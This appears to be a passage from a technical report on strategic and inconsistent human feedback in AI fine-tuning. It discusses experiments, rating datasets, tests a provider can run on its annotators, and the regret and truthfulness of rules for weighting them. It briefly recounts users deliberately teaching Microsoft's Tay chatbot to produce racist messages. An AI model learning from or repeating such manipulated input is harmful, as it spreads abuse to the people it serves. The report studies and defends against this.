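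$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

The strategic user believes that an algorithm chooses each new item based on earlier behaviour, so a response affects the later terms in the sum.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that watching it will lead to nothing but cat videos. Suppose, for a calculation derived here, that watching is worth 1 now and ignoring the video is worth 0. Each later item is worth 0.3 if the user watches, while ignoring the video leads to a mixture worth 0.5 per item. Watching is then better only when fewer than five items remain, but a naive user, who doesn't consider the effect on later items, always watches.

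The naive user's behaviour therefore depends neither on how the algorithm works nor on how many rounds are left. Researchers can test this without knowing what users truly like, by changing what users believe about the algorithm or the number of rounds left. If the users' behaviour then changes, the naive model fails.

Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed 657 of them. They told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. After a five-minute warm-up and before a second five-minute session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third the same about listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences between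 the groups could not come from the songs.

Participants who were told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. Those given no information fell in between. Separately, participants who were promised recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, as if they were getting through more music to give the algorithm more to learn from.

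Participants may have changed their behaviour partly to please the experimenters. Someone who hears that likes matter may press the like button because the study seems to be about likes. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations changed several behaviours even though it gave no hint about which behaviour they wanted. This reply is convincing for the promise, but less so for the information about the algorithm. If people responded to that information to get better recommendations, those expecting recommendations should have responded more strongly. Cen and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it.

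The experiment also didn't measure whether feedback was honest. Its main outcome was the total number of likes and dislikes, and someone who rates more songs may be rating all of them sincerely. The evidence of false feedback comes from a survey at the end. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want their recommendations to fill up with similar ones. In both cases, people gave false feedback to influence later recommendations, much like Ines labelling B as better than A to get a better choice in the next round.

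It is unclear how common this is. Cen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify the survey answers in ten separate sessions, and on average it counted 47% of respondents as clearly strategic. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, which is large for repeated readings of the same answers. The survey question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted respondents to remember some.

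The promise of recommendations seems to have a larger effect on people who have more to gain from them. It raised the number of ratings by about 4.7 among people who used music services more than once a week, and by only 1.5 among the rest. The researchers split people this way because they had accidentally left out the survey question they planned to use, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main results.

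The closest equivalent in fine-tuning to a recommender user is someone who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a released product. One person's feedback to a personal recommender largely determines what that person gets, but a user who shares a chatbot with millions of others has almost no influence over its next version, and therefore much less reason to choose feedback for its later effects. That reason should be stronger where the model adapts to one user, or where a small panel supplies most of the labels, as Bai and colleagues' 20 busiest crowdworkers did.

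Cen and colleagues also warn against comparing feedback collected under different algorithms. Users may press "like" more often after an update because they enjoy the new recommendations less and are trying harder to change them. A provider that treats every rise in thumbs-up ratings as a sign of satisfaction could keep an update that its users are trying to counteract.

### Eligibility claims, rain forecasts and a sabotaged chatbot

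Money is a simpler reason to misreport. Hao and Duan, citing earlier studies, say that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers lie about their eligibility for better-paid tasks. A researcher can detect this by randomly assigning workers to two groups and asking both the eligibility question, with a yes opening up a paid task for only one group. A large difference between the groups' answers is hard to explain without lying.

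When few workers are qualified for a specialist panel, even a low rate of lying can leave the panel mostly unqualified. Suppose a provider needs people with medical or legal experience to compare answers, and only 20 of 1,000 workers have it. If 5% of the other 980 falsely claim that experience, the panel will have 49 unqualified members and 20 qualified ones, so 71% will be unqualified (derived here). But lying about eligibility is weak evidence about whether annotators misreport their preferences.

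The "wet bias" in weather forecasting is closer in form, because forecasters report probabilities about events that everyone later observes. Hao and Duan describe it as a forecaster deliberately exaggerating the chance of rain to gain more influence over a platform's final prediction. But forecasters might also exaggerate to avoid complaints, since people probably complain more about unexpected rain than about predicted rain that never comes.

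An observer can check for exaggeration by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If it rains on only 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 20%, the forecasts are 15 percentage points too high. A forecaster who believed the chance was 5% but reported 20% would expect a squared-error loss of 0.07 per forecast, compared with 0.0475 for reporting 5% (derived here). The bias therefore suggests that the forecaster either honestly overestimates the chance of rain or has a goal other than a good squared-error score. An observer can't tell which from the weather records alone, and would also need to know what the forecaster privately believed, for example from a forecast made without an audience.

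None of these people were labelling responses for a language model. A closer case from public use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and that the account lasted 16 hours. The episode shows that some people will sabotage a live learning system when it is easy, but nobody knows what fraction of users joined in or how they would have behaved with a chatbot that didn't learn. Tay also learned from users' messages, while a fine-tuning loop usually lets users only choose between responses or rate them.

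### Contradictory labels without a strategy

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show why a provider that tried to identify strategic annotators by looking for people who contradict themselves would mostly flag people who aren't strategic. They examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, both of which use a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in a fifth of these pairs.

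One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100. The annotator had nothing obvious to gain from this. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings non-attitudes, meaning answers that people give only because a form requires them, without holding an opinion. Survey researchers have known about them since the 1960s.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four looked like misread tasks, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.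 The scheme has no category for strategic misreporting, so it can't rule it out, but most of the examples have a simpler explanation.

The wording of a request can also affect how people rate it. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. With only three pairs, this percentage might not hold for other requests.

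In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. This gap could arise even if no annotator wanted a more permissive model, though an auditor could easily mistake it for a campaign to produce one. Carelessness can lower the average. If a request deserves a score of 80 and 30% of the scores are random numbers between 0 and 100, the average falls to 71 (derived here), because random scores average 50. In addition, somebody who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scorers would tend to look more consistent.

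When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They say it is unknown whether this filtering improves a reward model. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a provider can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

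Consistency doesn't prove honesty either, since a strategic annotator can keep reporting the same false preferences. An honest annotator can also consistently disagree with the rest of the panel, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative when the others take it to mean comforting. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that a person who misunderstands how an environment works can give feedback that standard methods wrongly treat as a preference. A provider can therefore learn little about strategy from the labels alone. It has to change the annotators' incentives and see whether the labels change in response.

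### How a provider can test its own panel

The basic test is to randomise what annotators believe their labels will be used for. Everyone judges the same pairs, but only one group expects its labels to train the next model. Unstable opinions and odd readings of the instructions should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain a difference between the groups' labels.

It is safer to tell the comparison group that their labels will grade the current model than that their labels will be thrown away. People who expect their labels to be thrown away may stop trying. Their labels would then be noisier, and the training group's labels would look more decisive even if everyone was honest. If the comparison group's labels are used for grading, both groups have a reason to be careful, but only the training group can change the next model. The two notices should otherwise be as similar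 as possible, because small changes in wording affected behaviour in Cen and colleagues' experiment. They should also be true, so the provider has to use each group's labels as described.

The provider could also ask each annotator for both kinds of label, which reduces the number of people needed. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, participants who had trained an AI continued to behave as if they were still training it, so an annotator who starts with labels used for training may give the grading labels in the same way. The provider should therefore collect the grading labels first, or at least compare people who did the tasks in different orders.

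The provider should check how extreme probability reports are as well as their average. When Ines, Jack and Karim all exaggerated, their average moved by less than 0.07, but the average distance of their reports from 0.5 rose from 0.233 to 0.5 (derived here). Across many pairs, the changes in the averages may cancel out, since some will rise and others will fall, but the shift towards the ends of the scale won't.

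Extreme reports alone could reflect overconfidence, but it is a sign of strategy if they become more common when people expect the model to learn from their labels. A provider that uses the threshold rule for weights can look for a more specific pattern. The best report under that rule is always at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, so reports between those values should disappear soon after the provider introduces the rule.

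Binary labels can't be made more extreme, so the provider needs a baseline. It can have annotators judge a set of pairs, then judge the same pairs again a week later after reading one of the two notices. Some labels will change anyway, and the grading group shows how many. If 15% change in the grading group and 21% in the training group, the estimated effect of the training notice is six percentage points. The provider needs about 640 independent labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. But labels from the same person aren't independent. If each annotator gives 50 labels and changes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the provider needs about 2,200 labels, or 45 annotators, per group (derived here), which most providers could afford.

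If annotators give different feedback when they expect a model to learn from it, they are responding to how their labels will be used, but their reasons are still unclear. A fair-minded annotator may choose more carefully on behalf of future users, which some providers would welcome. To learn more about these reasons, the provider can show a random half of the annotators the panel's average report on each pair before they answer. The table shows how an annotator like Ines would be expected to react if her colleagues favour the first response more strongly than she does (derived here).

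| Explanation | Her labels train the next model instead of grading the current one | She sees that her colleagues favour the first response more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to pull the average towards her target | More extreme reports | Her report falls |
| She wants more weight under a rule based on outcomes | No change if the rule is the same | No change, unless she learns from her colleagues |
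| She wants a bonus for agreement | No change if the bonus is the same | Her report rises |
| She wants the model to treat others well | Reports shift towards what she thinks is right for them | No clear prediction |
| She has no stable opinion | Little change on average | Her report may rise if she takes the average as a hint |

When an annotator learns that others are more confident in the first response, a rise in her own reported confidence is ambiguous, since she may honestly be treating their opinions as evidence. A fall is much harder to explain without strategy, because an honest annotator would have little reason to become less confident. The provider should run this test on a small sample and keep those labels out of training, because showing annotators the average also gives strategic ones the information they need to exploit it.

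The provider can test for steering by randomly varying how many rounds annotators have left. An annotator in the last round has no later model to improve, so if annotators label differently when they know their contract is about to end, some of them may have been planning ahead. They may also be losing interest, so the provider should check whether their accuracy on easy questions with known answers falls at the same time. Such questions are less useful for detecting strategic feedback, because an annotator who recognises them can answer them honestly and misreport on the rest.

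All of these tests measure averages. Cen and colleagues could not tell how many of their participants behaved strategically, because each person experienced only one combination of conditions and nobody can observe what that person would have done in another. Similarly, a provider may learn that its annotators respond to incentives without learning which ones do, so a positive result is a reason to change the rule for weights or pay but a poor basis for dismissing anyone. Even if a test finds no effect, it could easily have missed a single strategic annotator among honest colleagues, which was enough to change the outcome in several of the examples above.

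## Measuring the provider's loss as regret

A provider that wants to change how it combines its annotators' reports first needs a way to measure what the current rule costs. Hao and Duan use regret, the comparison with the best single annotator. For $T$ rounds with $m_t$ pairs of responses in round $t$, their formula is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(P) \;-\; \min_{i}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(p_i), \qquad \ell_t(q) = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j}\left(q_j^t - Y_j^t\right)^2$$

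Here $\ell_t(q)$ is the loss in round $t$ from using the probabilities $q$, one for each pair. The first part of $R(T)$ is the provider's loss, which is the squared difference between $P_j^t$ and $Y_j^t$, averaged over the pairs in each round and summed over the rounds. $P_j^t$ is the aggregate for pair $j$, which the provider computes from the reports using that round's weights. $Y_j^t$ is the outcome it learns later, 1 if the first response proved better and 0 if the second did. Because the loss is averaged within each round, a round with 50 pairs counts as much as one with 5,000, and no round can add more than 1.

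The second part repeats this calculation for each annotator alone, using their belief $p_{i,j}^t$ instead of their report, and keeps the smallest total. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, drew this distinction between beliefs and reports for forecasters who want to look credible. They note that a guarantee relative to the best reported forecasts isn't immediately meaningful.

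### Two rounds with three annotators

Suppose the provider weights Ines, Jack and Karim equally and asks about one pair of responses each round. The table shows the probability each person gives to the first response, with the squared error in brackets. All figures were calculated for this report.

| | Round 1: first response proves better | Round 2: second response proves better | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
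| Ines | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.05 |
| Jack | 0.7 (0.09) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.25 |
| Karim | 0.2 (0.64) | 0.6 (0.36) | 1.00 |
| Aggregate | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.32 |

If all three report honestly, the regret is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27. If Ines instead reports 0.3 in the first round rather than 0.9, the aggregate falls to 0.4, the provider's total loss rises to 0.52, and the regret rises to 0.47. If the provider judged annotators by their reports, Jack would become the best annotator with a loss of 0.25, and the regret would still be 0.27, because Ines's false report would raise the benchmark loss and the provider's loss by the same amount.

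The regret of 0.47 has two sources. Misreporting adds 0.20, which is how much higher the provider's loss is with the actual reports than with honest ones. The other 0.27 comes from the equal weights and would remain if everyone reported honestly. Misreporting can also lower the regret. If Ines rounds her beliefs to 1 and 0, the regret falls to about 0.20, below the 0.27 under honest reporting, because she exaggerates in the right direction both times.

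A provider can't calculate regret directly because it doesn't see the raters' beliefs. It can calculate regret from their reports only if it has good reason to think the reports are honest.

### Equal weights

Hao and Duan (2024) prove that regret under equal weighting can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. They write this as $O(T)$, which strictly means only that regret grows no faster than $T$. That is true of every rule, since no round can add more than 1 to regret, but their proof also gives a lower limit.

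The proof constructs a panel in which one annotator always gives the better response a probability of 1. That annotator's total loss is zero, so the regret equals the provider's total loss. The other annotators are so far off that the aggregate's squared error is at least one half on every pair, so the regret is at least $T/2$, or 25 after 50 rounds.

With $N$ annotators, if the others are off by $e$ on average, the provider's loss on each pair is

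$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\,e\right)^2$$

This can reach one half only if there are at least four annotators. With exactly four, the other three must put an average probability of at least 0.94 on the worse response (derived here). Few panels are that bad, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the other three always report 0.5, the provider still loses about 0.14 per round, and that loss never shrinks because the perfect annotator's weight stays at a quarter. A rule that lowers the weight of inaccurate annotators can avoid this persistent loss.

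The regret in this proof is the same whether the other annotators sincerely hold mistaken beliefs or know the right answers and lie, because the perfect annotator's loss is zero in both cases. The annotators in Hao and Duan's game have no reason to lie under equal weighting, since they want only weight and everyone gets the same weight whatever they report. The result therefore measures how much the provider loses by failing to single out the best annotator, rather than the harm from lying.

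It is also a worst case, and averaging can do better than the best annotator. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, uses an identity from 1994 that shows when this happens. For a plain average $\bar r$ of $N$ reports,

$$(\bar r - Y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(r_i - Y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The squared error of the average report equals the annotators' mean squared error minus the spread of their reports. With honest reports, equal weighting therefore has positive regret only if the best annotator's loss is below the panel's mean loss by more than the spread. In the table above, the mean loss is 0.433, the spread is 0.113 and Ines's loss is 0.05, so the regret is again 0.433 − 0.113 − 0.05 = 0.27.

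Suppose instead that the rounds alternate between coding and medical questions. Ines gives the better response 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on medicine, and Jack does the reverse. Each of them loses 0.26 over two rounds. Their average is 0.7 in both rounds and loses 0.18 in total, so the regret is −0.08 and becomes more negative with each additional pair of rounds (derived here).

Equal weights also have a good record in practice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation is that a forecaster has to estimate the best weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. This evidence comes from forecasting, so it may not apply to a panel in which a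 few annotators are much better than the rest.

In Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation with 100 annotators, averaging had positive regret for every number of rounds they plotted. They describe the simulated beliefs only as random numbers between 0 and 1. If those numbers had been uniform and unrelated to the outcomes, each annotator would have lost about 0.33 per round and the averaged belief about 0.25, so averaging would have had negative regret after the first few rounds (derived here). The simulated annotators must therefore have differed in accuracy in some way they don't describe.

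### The median

A provider can instead train on the median report. With an even number of annotators, Hao and Duan take the lower of the two middle reports. In the two-round example, the medians are 0.7 and 0.4, and the regret is 0.20, somewhat less than under averaging.

Hao and Duan reach different conclusions in their two papers about whether annotators report honestly under this rule. In the 2024 paper, they call the median untruthful. They assume that an annotator gains weight only if the provider selects their report as the median. If everyone else reports 0.4, for example, an annotator who also reports 0.4 has the same chance of selection as the others, and one who reports a different number has no chance. Everyone therefore reports the same number, which can be any number, regardless of what anyone believes. This argument requires at least three annotators. With two, the provider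 takes the lower report, so each annotator would try to report a lower number than the other (derived here).

The 2026 paper accepts a classical result by Moulin that supports the opposite conclusion. Moulin's voters each have a favourite point on a line and want the outcome as close to it as possible. If the outcome is the median of their reports, no voter can gain by misreporting. In the earlier averaging example, Ines wants the aggregate at 0.6, Jack at 0.7 and Karim at 0.9. If they report these numbers, the median is 0.7, which is what Jack wants. Ines would like it lower, but her report is already below the median, so lowering her report changes nothing, and raising it can only move the median further from 0.6. Karim would like the median higher, but he can't raise it for the same reason. Hao and Duan note that no group can misreport together in a way that benefits all its members either.

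Each argument is sound for the motive it assumes. A provider that gives extra pay or credit to whoever supplied the median report creates the incentive described in the 2024 paper. If annotators only want to move the aggregate, Moulin's result applies, and the three who reported 0, 1 and 1 under averaging would report honestly. However, his result covers a single decision, so an annotator who wants to steer the next comparison could still gain from a false report now.

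The 2026 paper proves that the median's regret can grow in proportion to $T$ "even under truthful reporting". The construction resembles the one for averaging. One annotator is always right, while the median report has a squared error of at least one half. An error that large requires at least half the panel to give the better response a probability below 0.3. If three annotators honestly report 1, 0.2 and 0.1 for a response that proves better, the squared error is 0.64 for the median and only 0.32 for the average (derived here). The median doesn't depend on how far the best annotator's report is from the middle, so an accurate minority has even less influence than under averaging.

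The 2026 paper's conclusion still lists the median among the rules that are not truthful. The only support for this claim is the earlier argument about wanting to be the median, since the appendix proves only the regret result.

The paper's synthetic experiment also uses a panel on which the median does badly. The best of the five annotators missed the outcome by at most 0.1, and the others by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The median is therefore off by about 0.6, a loss of 0.36 per round, while weighting the annotators equally would give a loss of about 0.28 (derived here). Finding the best annotator is unusually valuable on this panel because the other four did no better than someone who always reports 0.5.

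### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) does adjust weights, but without using outcomes. Hao and Duan's 2026 proof uses a standard version with binary labels, in which each annotator has an estimated reliability, the probability that their label is right. If everyone starts with the same reliability $w$ above one half, and $k$ of $N$ annotators choose a response, EM gives that response the following probability of being better:

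$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{2k-N}}$$

It then raises the reliability of annotators who agreed with this estimate and lowers that of the others.

Suppose Ines and her two colleagues all start with a reliability of 0.7, and EM gives that starting value the same influence as ten earlier labels. Both colleagues choose the second response. If Ines also chooses it, EM puts the probability that the second response is the right choice at 0.93 and raises her reliability to 0.72. If she chooses the first, EM puts that probability at 0.70 and lowers her reliability to 0.66 (derived here). Her own belief affects neither the probability nor her updated reliability.

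This shows that EM isn't strategyproof, since lying would be her best choice if her colleagues gave certain labels. She might still be honest when she has to guess their labels, since she may expect most of them to agree with her.

To measure the regret, Hao and Duan assume that one annotator is always right and at least two others always report the opposite. EM can converge to estimates that rate the majority as reliable and the accurate annotator as unreliable. The provider then trains on the wrong answer every time, so its regret is $T$, the largest possible. Hao and Duan claim only that this can happen, because EM's result depends on where it starts.

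The opposite view, that the dissenter is always right and the others always wrong, fits the same labels equally well. Without an outcome, the reports are not enough to determine which view is correct. Assuming that annotators are usually right favours the majority, and EM and the median do well when that assumption holds. The next table compares the three rules over 50 rounds (derived here, assuming that EM settles on the majority's answer).

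| Panel of five | Regret with equal weights | Regret with the median | Regret with EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always right, four always wrong | 32 | 50 | about 50 |
| Four always right, one always wrong | 2 | 0 | about 0 |

All three rules can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$, but a provider would lose little by using any of them if the majority is usually right.

### What regret leaves out

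Regret measures the quality of the labels the provider trains on, not the quality of the trained model. If the first response proves better, moving the aggregate from 0.45 to 0.55 reduces the loss by 0.10, while moving it from 0.85 to 0.95 reduces it by only 0.02. By the DPO formula with $\beta = 0.5$, the first change raises the factor by which the target model favours that response, relative to the reference model, from 0.67 to 1.5, while the second raises it from 32 to 361 (derived here). Regret also weights all pairs in a round equally, so a pair about a drug dose counts as much as one about a joke.

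Hao and Duan therefore test their trained models separately, using a win-rate, which is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. Among the existing rules they tried, the median produced the model with the highest win-rate, even though the median's worst-case regret is linear. But the win-rate ignores questions that the original model got right and the new one gets wrong. On a test of 5,000 questions, a model that corrects 1,000 answers and spoils 1,200 has a win-rate of 20%, although it is less accurate than the original (derived here).

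Measuring regret also requires an outcome that shows which response was better. In the 2024 paper, this comes from customers' experience with the released model. The 2026 paper uses questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was in use. For traffic, the provider can wait for data from nearly 40,000 detectors under California's roads. Hao and Duan say that such checks aren't available for generic crowdsourcing tasks like those on Mechanical Turk. A provider can't measure regret this way on questions of tone or taste. If annotators want different things and neither response is correct, the provider needs another measure, such as social welfare.

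Regret is a less useful measure when recorded outcomes are unreliable. Hao and Duan consider outcomes that are wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, independently of the reports. Each of the two parts of the regret can then change by up to $\epsilon$ per round, so their limit on total regret over $T$ rounds rises by $2\epsilon T$, which is 10 for 5% errors over 100 rounds. Systematic errors are worse, because if customers give a thumbs-up to flattery, an annotator who favours flattering answers may have the lowest measured loss, and a provider could reach zero regret by copying that annotator.

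Even with perfect outcomes, low regret doesn't mean accurate labels. If every annotator gives the better response a probability of 0.1, the regret is zero and the provider loses 0.81 per round. One fixed annotator can also be too weak a benchmark when annotators have different strengths. Averaging Ines's and Jack's reports on coding and medicine gave negative regret, with a loss of 0.09 per round. Following Ines on coding and Jack on medicine would have reduced the loss to 0.01. Hao and Duan recognise that annotators may see only some kinds of question, and leave this case to future work.

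Finally, the formula scores the best annotator on pairs that the provider's own choices helped to produce. If the provider had followed Ines from the start, it would have trained a different model, which would have written different responses. Roughgarden and Schrijvers avoid this problem by assuming an oblivious adversary, whose outcomes don't depend on what the forecaster does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is inadequate when the environment responds to the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further, saying that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in that setting.

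Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by making one fixed choice from the start, accounting for how the environment would have responded. Suppose a provider loses 10 over 50 rounds and Ines would have lost 8 on the same pairs. The provider's ordinary regret is 2. Now suppose that following Ines from the start would have led to a model whose responses were easier for her to judge, so that she would have lost 4. The policy regret is then 6 (derived here).

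Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues proved that a learner that sees only the loss from the option it chose cannot guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ if the environment can respond to the whole history. If the environment's memory is limited, the learner can achieve such a guarantee, for example by keeping the same choice for blocks of rounds longer than that memory. But fine-tuning loops may have long memories. For example, a first-round label helped train all six of Meta's Llama 3 reward models.

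## Reweighting annotators by their past accuracy

Equal weights, the median and EM can all leave a provider with a loss that never shrinks, even when one annotator is nearly always right. A provider that learns outcomes can gradually find that annotator by cutting each person's weight in proportion to their error. Hao and Duan proposed this method for fine-tuning in 2024. They proved that annotators who want more weight will report honestly, and that the provider's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The honesty result depends on what annotators want and expect, and the regret bound is little guide to a loop that runs only a year or two.

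### The rule

Every weight starts at 1. In each round, the provider collects reports on $m_t$ pairs, trains on their weighted averages, releases the model and learns which response in each pair proved better. It then multiplies each annotator's weight by one minus $\alpha$ times their mean squared error:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1 - \alpha L_i^t\big), \qquad L_i^t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_j \big(r_{i,j}^t - Y_j^t\big)^2$$

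The step size $\alpha$ sets how sharply the provider cuts an annotator's weight for errors. Weights can only fall, but the aggregate depends on their ratios, so an annotator gains influence when their weight falls more slowly than the others'.

The two rounds from the regret example show the effect of reweighting with $\alpha = 0.2$ (derived here). In the first round, Ines, Jack and Karim gave the first response 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and it proved better, so their weights become 0.998, 0.982 and 0.872. In the second round, where the second response proves better, the aggregate is 0.391 instead of the 0.400 that equal weights would give, a tiny improvement from one update. After 50 rounds alternating between these two, Ines has 73% of the total weight, Jack has 26% and Karim has less than 1%.

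The rule is older than its use in fine-tuning. Roughgarden and Schrijvers called it the standard update in 2017, and observed that experts who want more weight have no reason to lie under it when the provider scores them by squared error. Scoring by absolute error, however, rewards exaggeration. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that if the provider's own loss is absolute error, no natural rule, truthful or not, can bring regret per round to zero with selfish experts.

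### Why honest reports earn the most weight

Suppose an annotator has belief $p$ about a single pair and reports $r$. The expected squared error is $(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as for any squared-error score, so the expected new weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^{t+1}\big] = w^t\Big(1 - \alpha\big[(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big]\Big)$$

The average factor multiplying an annotator's weight is highest when the report $r$ equals the annotator's belief $p$. With a belief of 0.7 and $\alpha = 0.2$, an honest report multiplies the weight by 0.958 on average, and a report of 1 multiplies it by 0.940. With many pairs, the errors are averaged, so the annotator does best by being honest about each pair. Colleagues' reports don't appear in the formula, so an annotator doesn't need to guess them.

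Hao and Duan extend this to later rounds. Each round's factor multiplies every later weight, so a false report that lowers the expected weight in the next round also lowers it in every round after that. An annotator who wants the largest expected total weight therefore reports honestly in every round.

That step needs an assumption about how the rounds are connected. Suppose Ines believes with probability 0.7 that customers like short answers, and that the short answer will therefore prove better in this round. If she is right, she will predict their later choices well, with an expected loss of 0.09 per round. If she is wrong, she will have no idea what they want and will lose 0.25 per round. She will keep more of her weight in the first case, so having weight after this round is more valuable to her then. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 50 more rounds to come, her best report now is about 0.81 instead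 of 0.7 (derived here). The rule is truthful over many rounds only if today's outcome is unrelated to how well an annotator will do later. Hao and Duan (2026) explicitly assume, in another proof, that outcomes are independent across rounds, but customers' tastes probably persist for longer than a week.

The proof also assumes that an annotator's current report doesn't affect later pairs, but in online fine-tuning the updated model generates those pairs. One annotator in a large panel has little influence over them, but a few annotators who supply most of the labels may have some.

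Whether annotators report honestly also depends on how they benefit from their weight. Hao and Duan note that the rule remains truthful if an annotator's benefit is any increasing function of the expected total weight, but that they can't extend the proof to someone whose benefit is a nonlinear function of the weights themselves. A cut-off, for example, can give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose the provider uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and renews contracts only for annotators whose weight is at least 0.99 after the first round. If Ines honestly reports 0.7, her weight will be at most 0.982 and she will be dropped. If she reports 0.8, she has a 0.7 chance of ending at 0.992 and being renewed (derived here). A provider that wants honest reports should therefore make any pay that depends on weight proportional to it, and avoid thresholds, prizes and leaderboards.

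Even where honest reporting is an annotator's best strategy, its advantage may be small. If Ines exaggerates from 0.7 to 1 on one of 50 pairs, she loses about 0.04% of her weight on average (derived here). An annotator in a hurry might accept that loss to avoid thinking about the question. Someone who wants to move today's aggregate may also accept a loss of weight. An annotator who reports 0 on every pair when their belief is 0.6 ends up with about 8% less weight than an honest annotator. In the last round, the loss doesn't reduce the annotator's influence, because no later aggregate uses the new weight.

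### Exaggeration under Hedge

Hedge, the best-known rule of this kind, multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small $\eta$ this is almost the same as multiplying by $1 - \eta L$, but Hedge isn't truthful. Hao and Duan prove this by showing that an annotator whose belief is above 0.5 can raise their expected weight by reporting slightly more than they believe. An annotator whose belief is below 0.5 gains by reporting slightly less.

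Their proof doesn't give the size of the exaggeration, but it follows from setting the derivative of the expected weight to zero (derived here). With one pair per round, the best report $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\eta(2r-1)}$$

For a belief of 0.7, the best report is about 0.81 at a learning rate of 1, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.71 at 0.1.

Annotators gain from exaggerating because of the exponential curve's shape. A bold report makes the loss smaller if the annotator is right and larger if they are wrong. It raises the loss on average, and under the linear rule the average penalty rises too. But the exponential curve flattens as the loss grows, so a large loss reduces the annotator's weight by less than it would under the linear rule. The annotator therefore keeps most of the benefit of a bold report that is right and loses less weight when it is wrong.

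The incentive to exaggerate is small in practice. At a learning rate of 1, the best exaggeration raises the expected factor only from 0.824 to 0.831. The incentive also shrinks when each round has many pairs, because Hedge then applies the curve to the average loss. If Ines treats 20 pairs as independent, each one counts as if the learning rate were a twentieth as large, so at a rate of 0.5 her best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.702. If she expects all 20 outcomes to go the same way, her best report is 0.75 again (derived here).

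### The regret proof

Hao and Duan bound the regret by following the sum of all weights, $W_t$, which starts at the number of annotators, $N$. The sum can't be smaller than any one person's weight. If annotator $b$ is the best in hindsight, then after $T$ rounds

$$W_{T+1} \;\ge\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\alpha L_b^t\big)$$

As long as $\alpha$ is below one half, the inequality $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$ turns this product into a sum:

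$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\ge\; -\alpha\sum_t L_b^t - \alpha^2 T$$

So if the best annotator has a low total loss, a good deal of weight must remain.

The sum also can't stay large if the panel's weight sits with inaccurate annotators. Let $\bar L^t$ be the panel's average loss in round $t$, with each annotator counted by their share. Each round multiplies the sum by exactly $1 - \alpha \bar L^t$, and Hao and Duan use this to show that

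$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\le\; \ln N - \alpha\sum_t \bar L^t + \frac{\alpha^2 T}{8}$$

Putting the two limits together and dividing by $\alpha$ gives

$$\sum_t \bar L^t - \sum_t L_b^t \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9\alpha T}{8}$$

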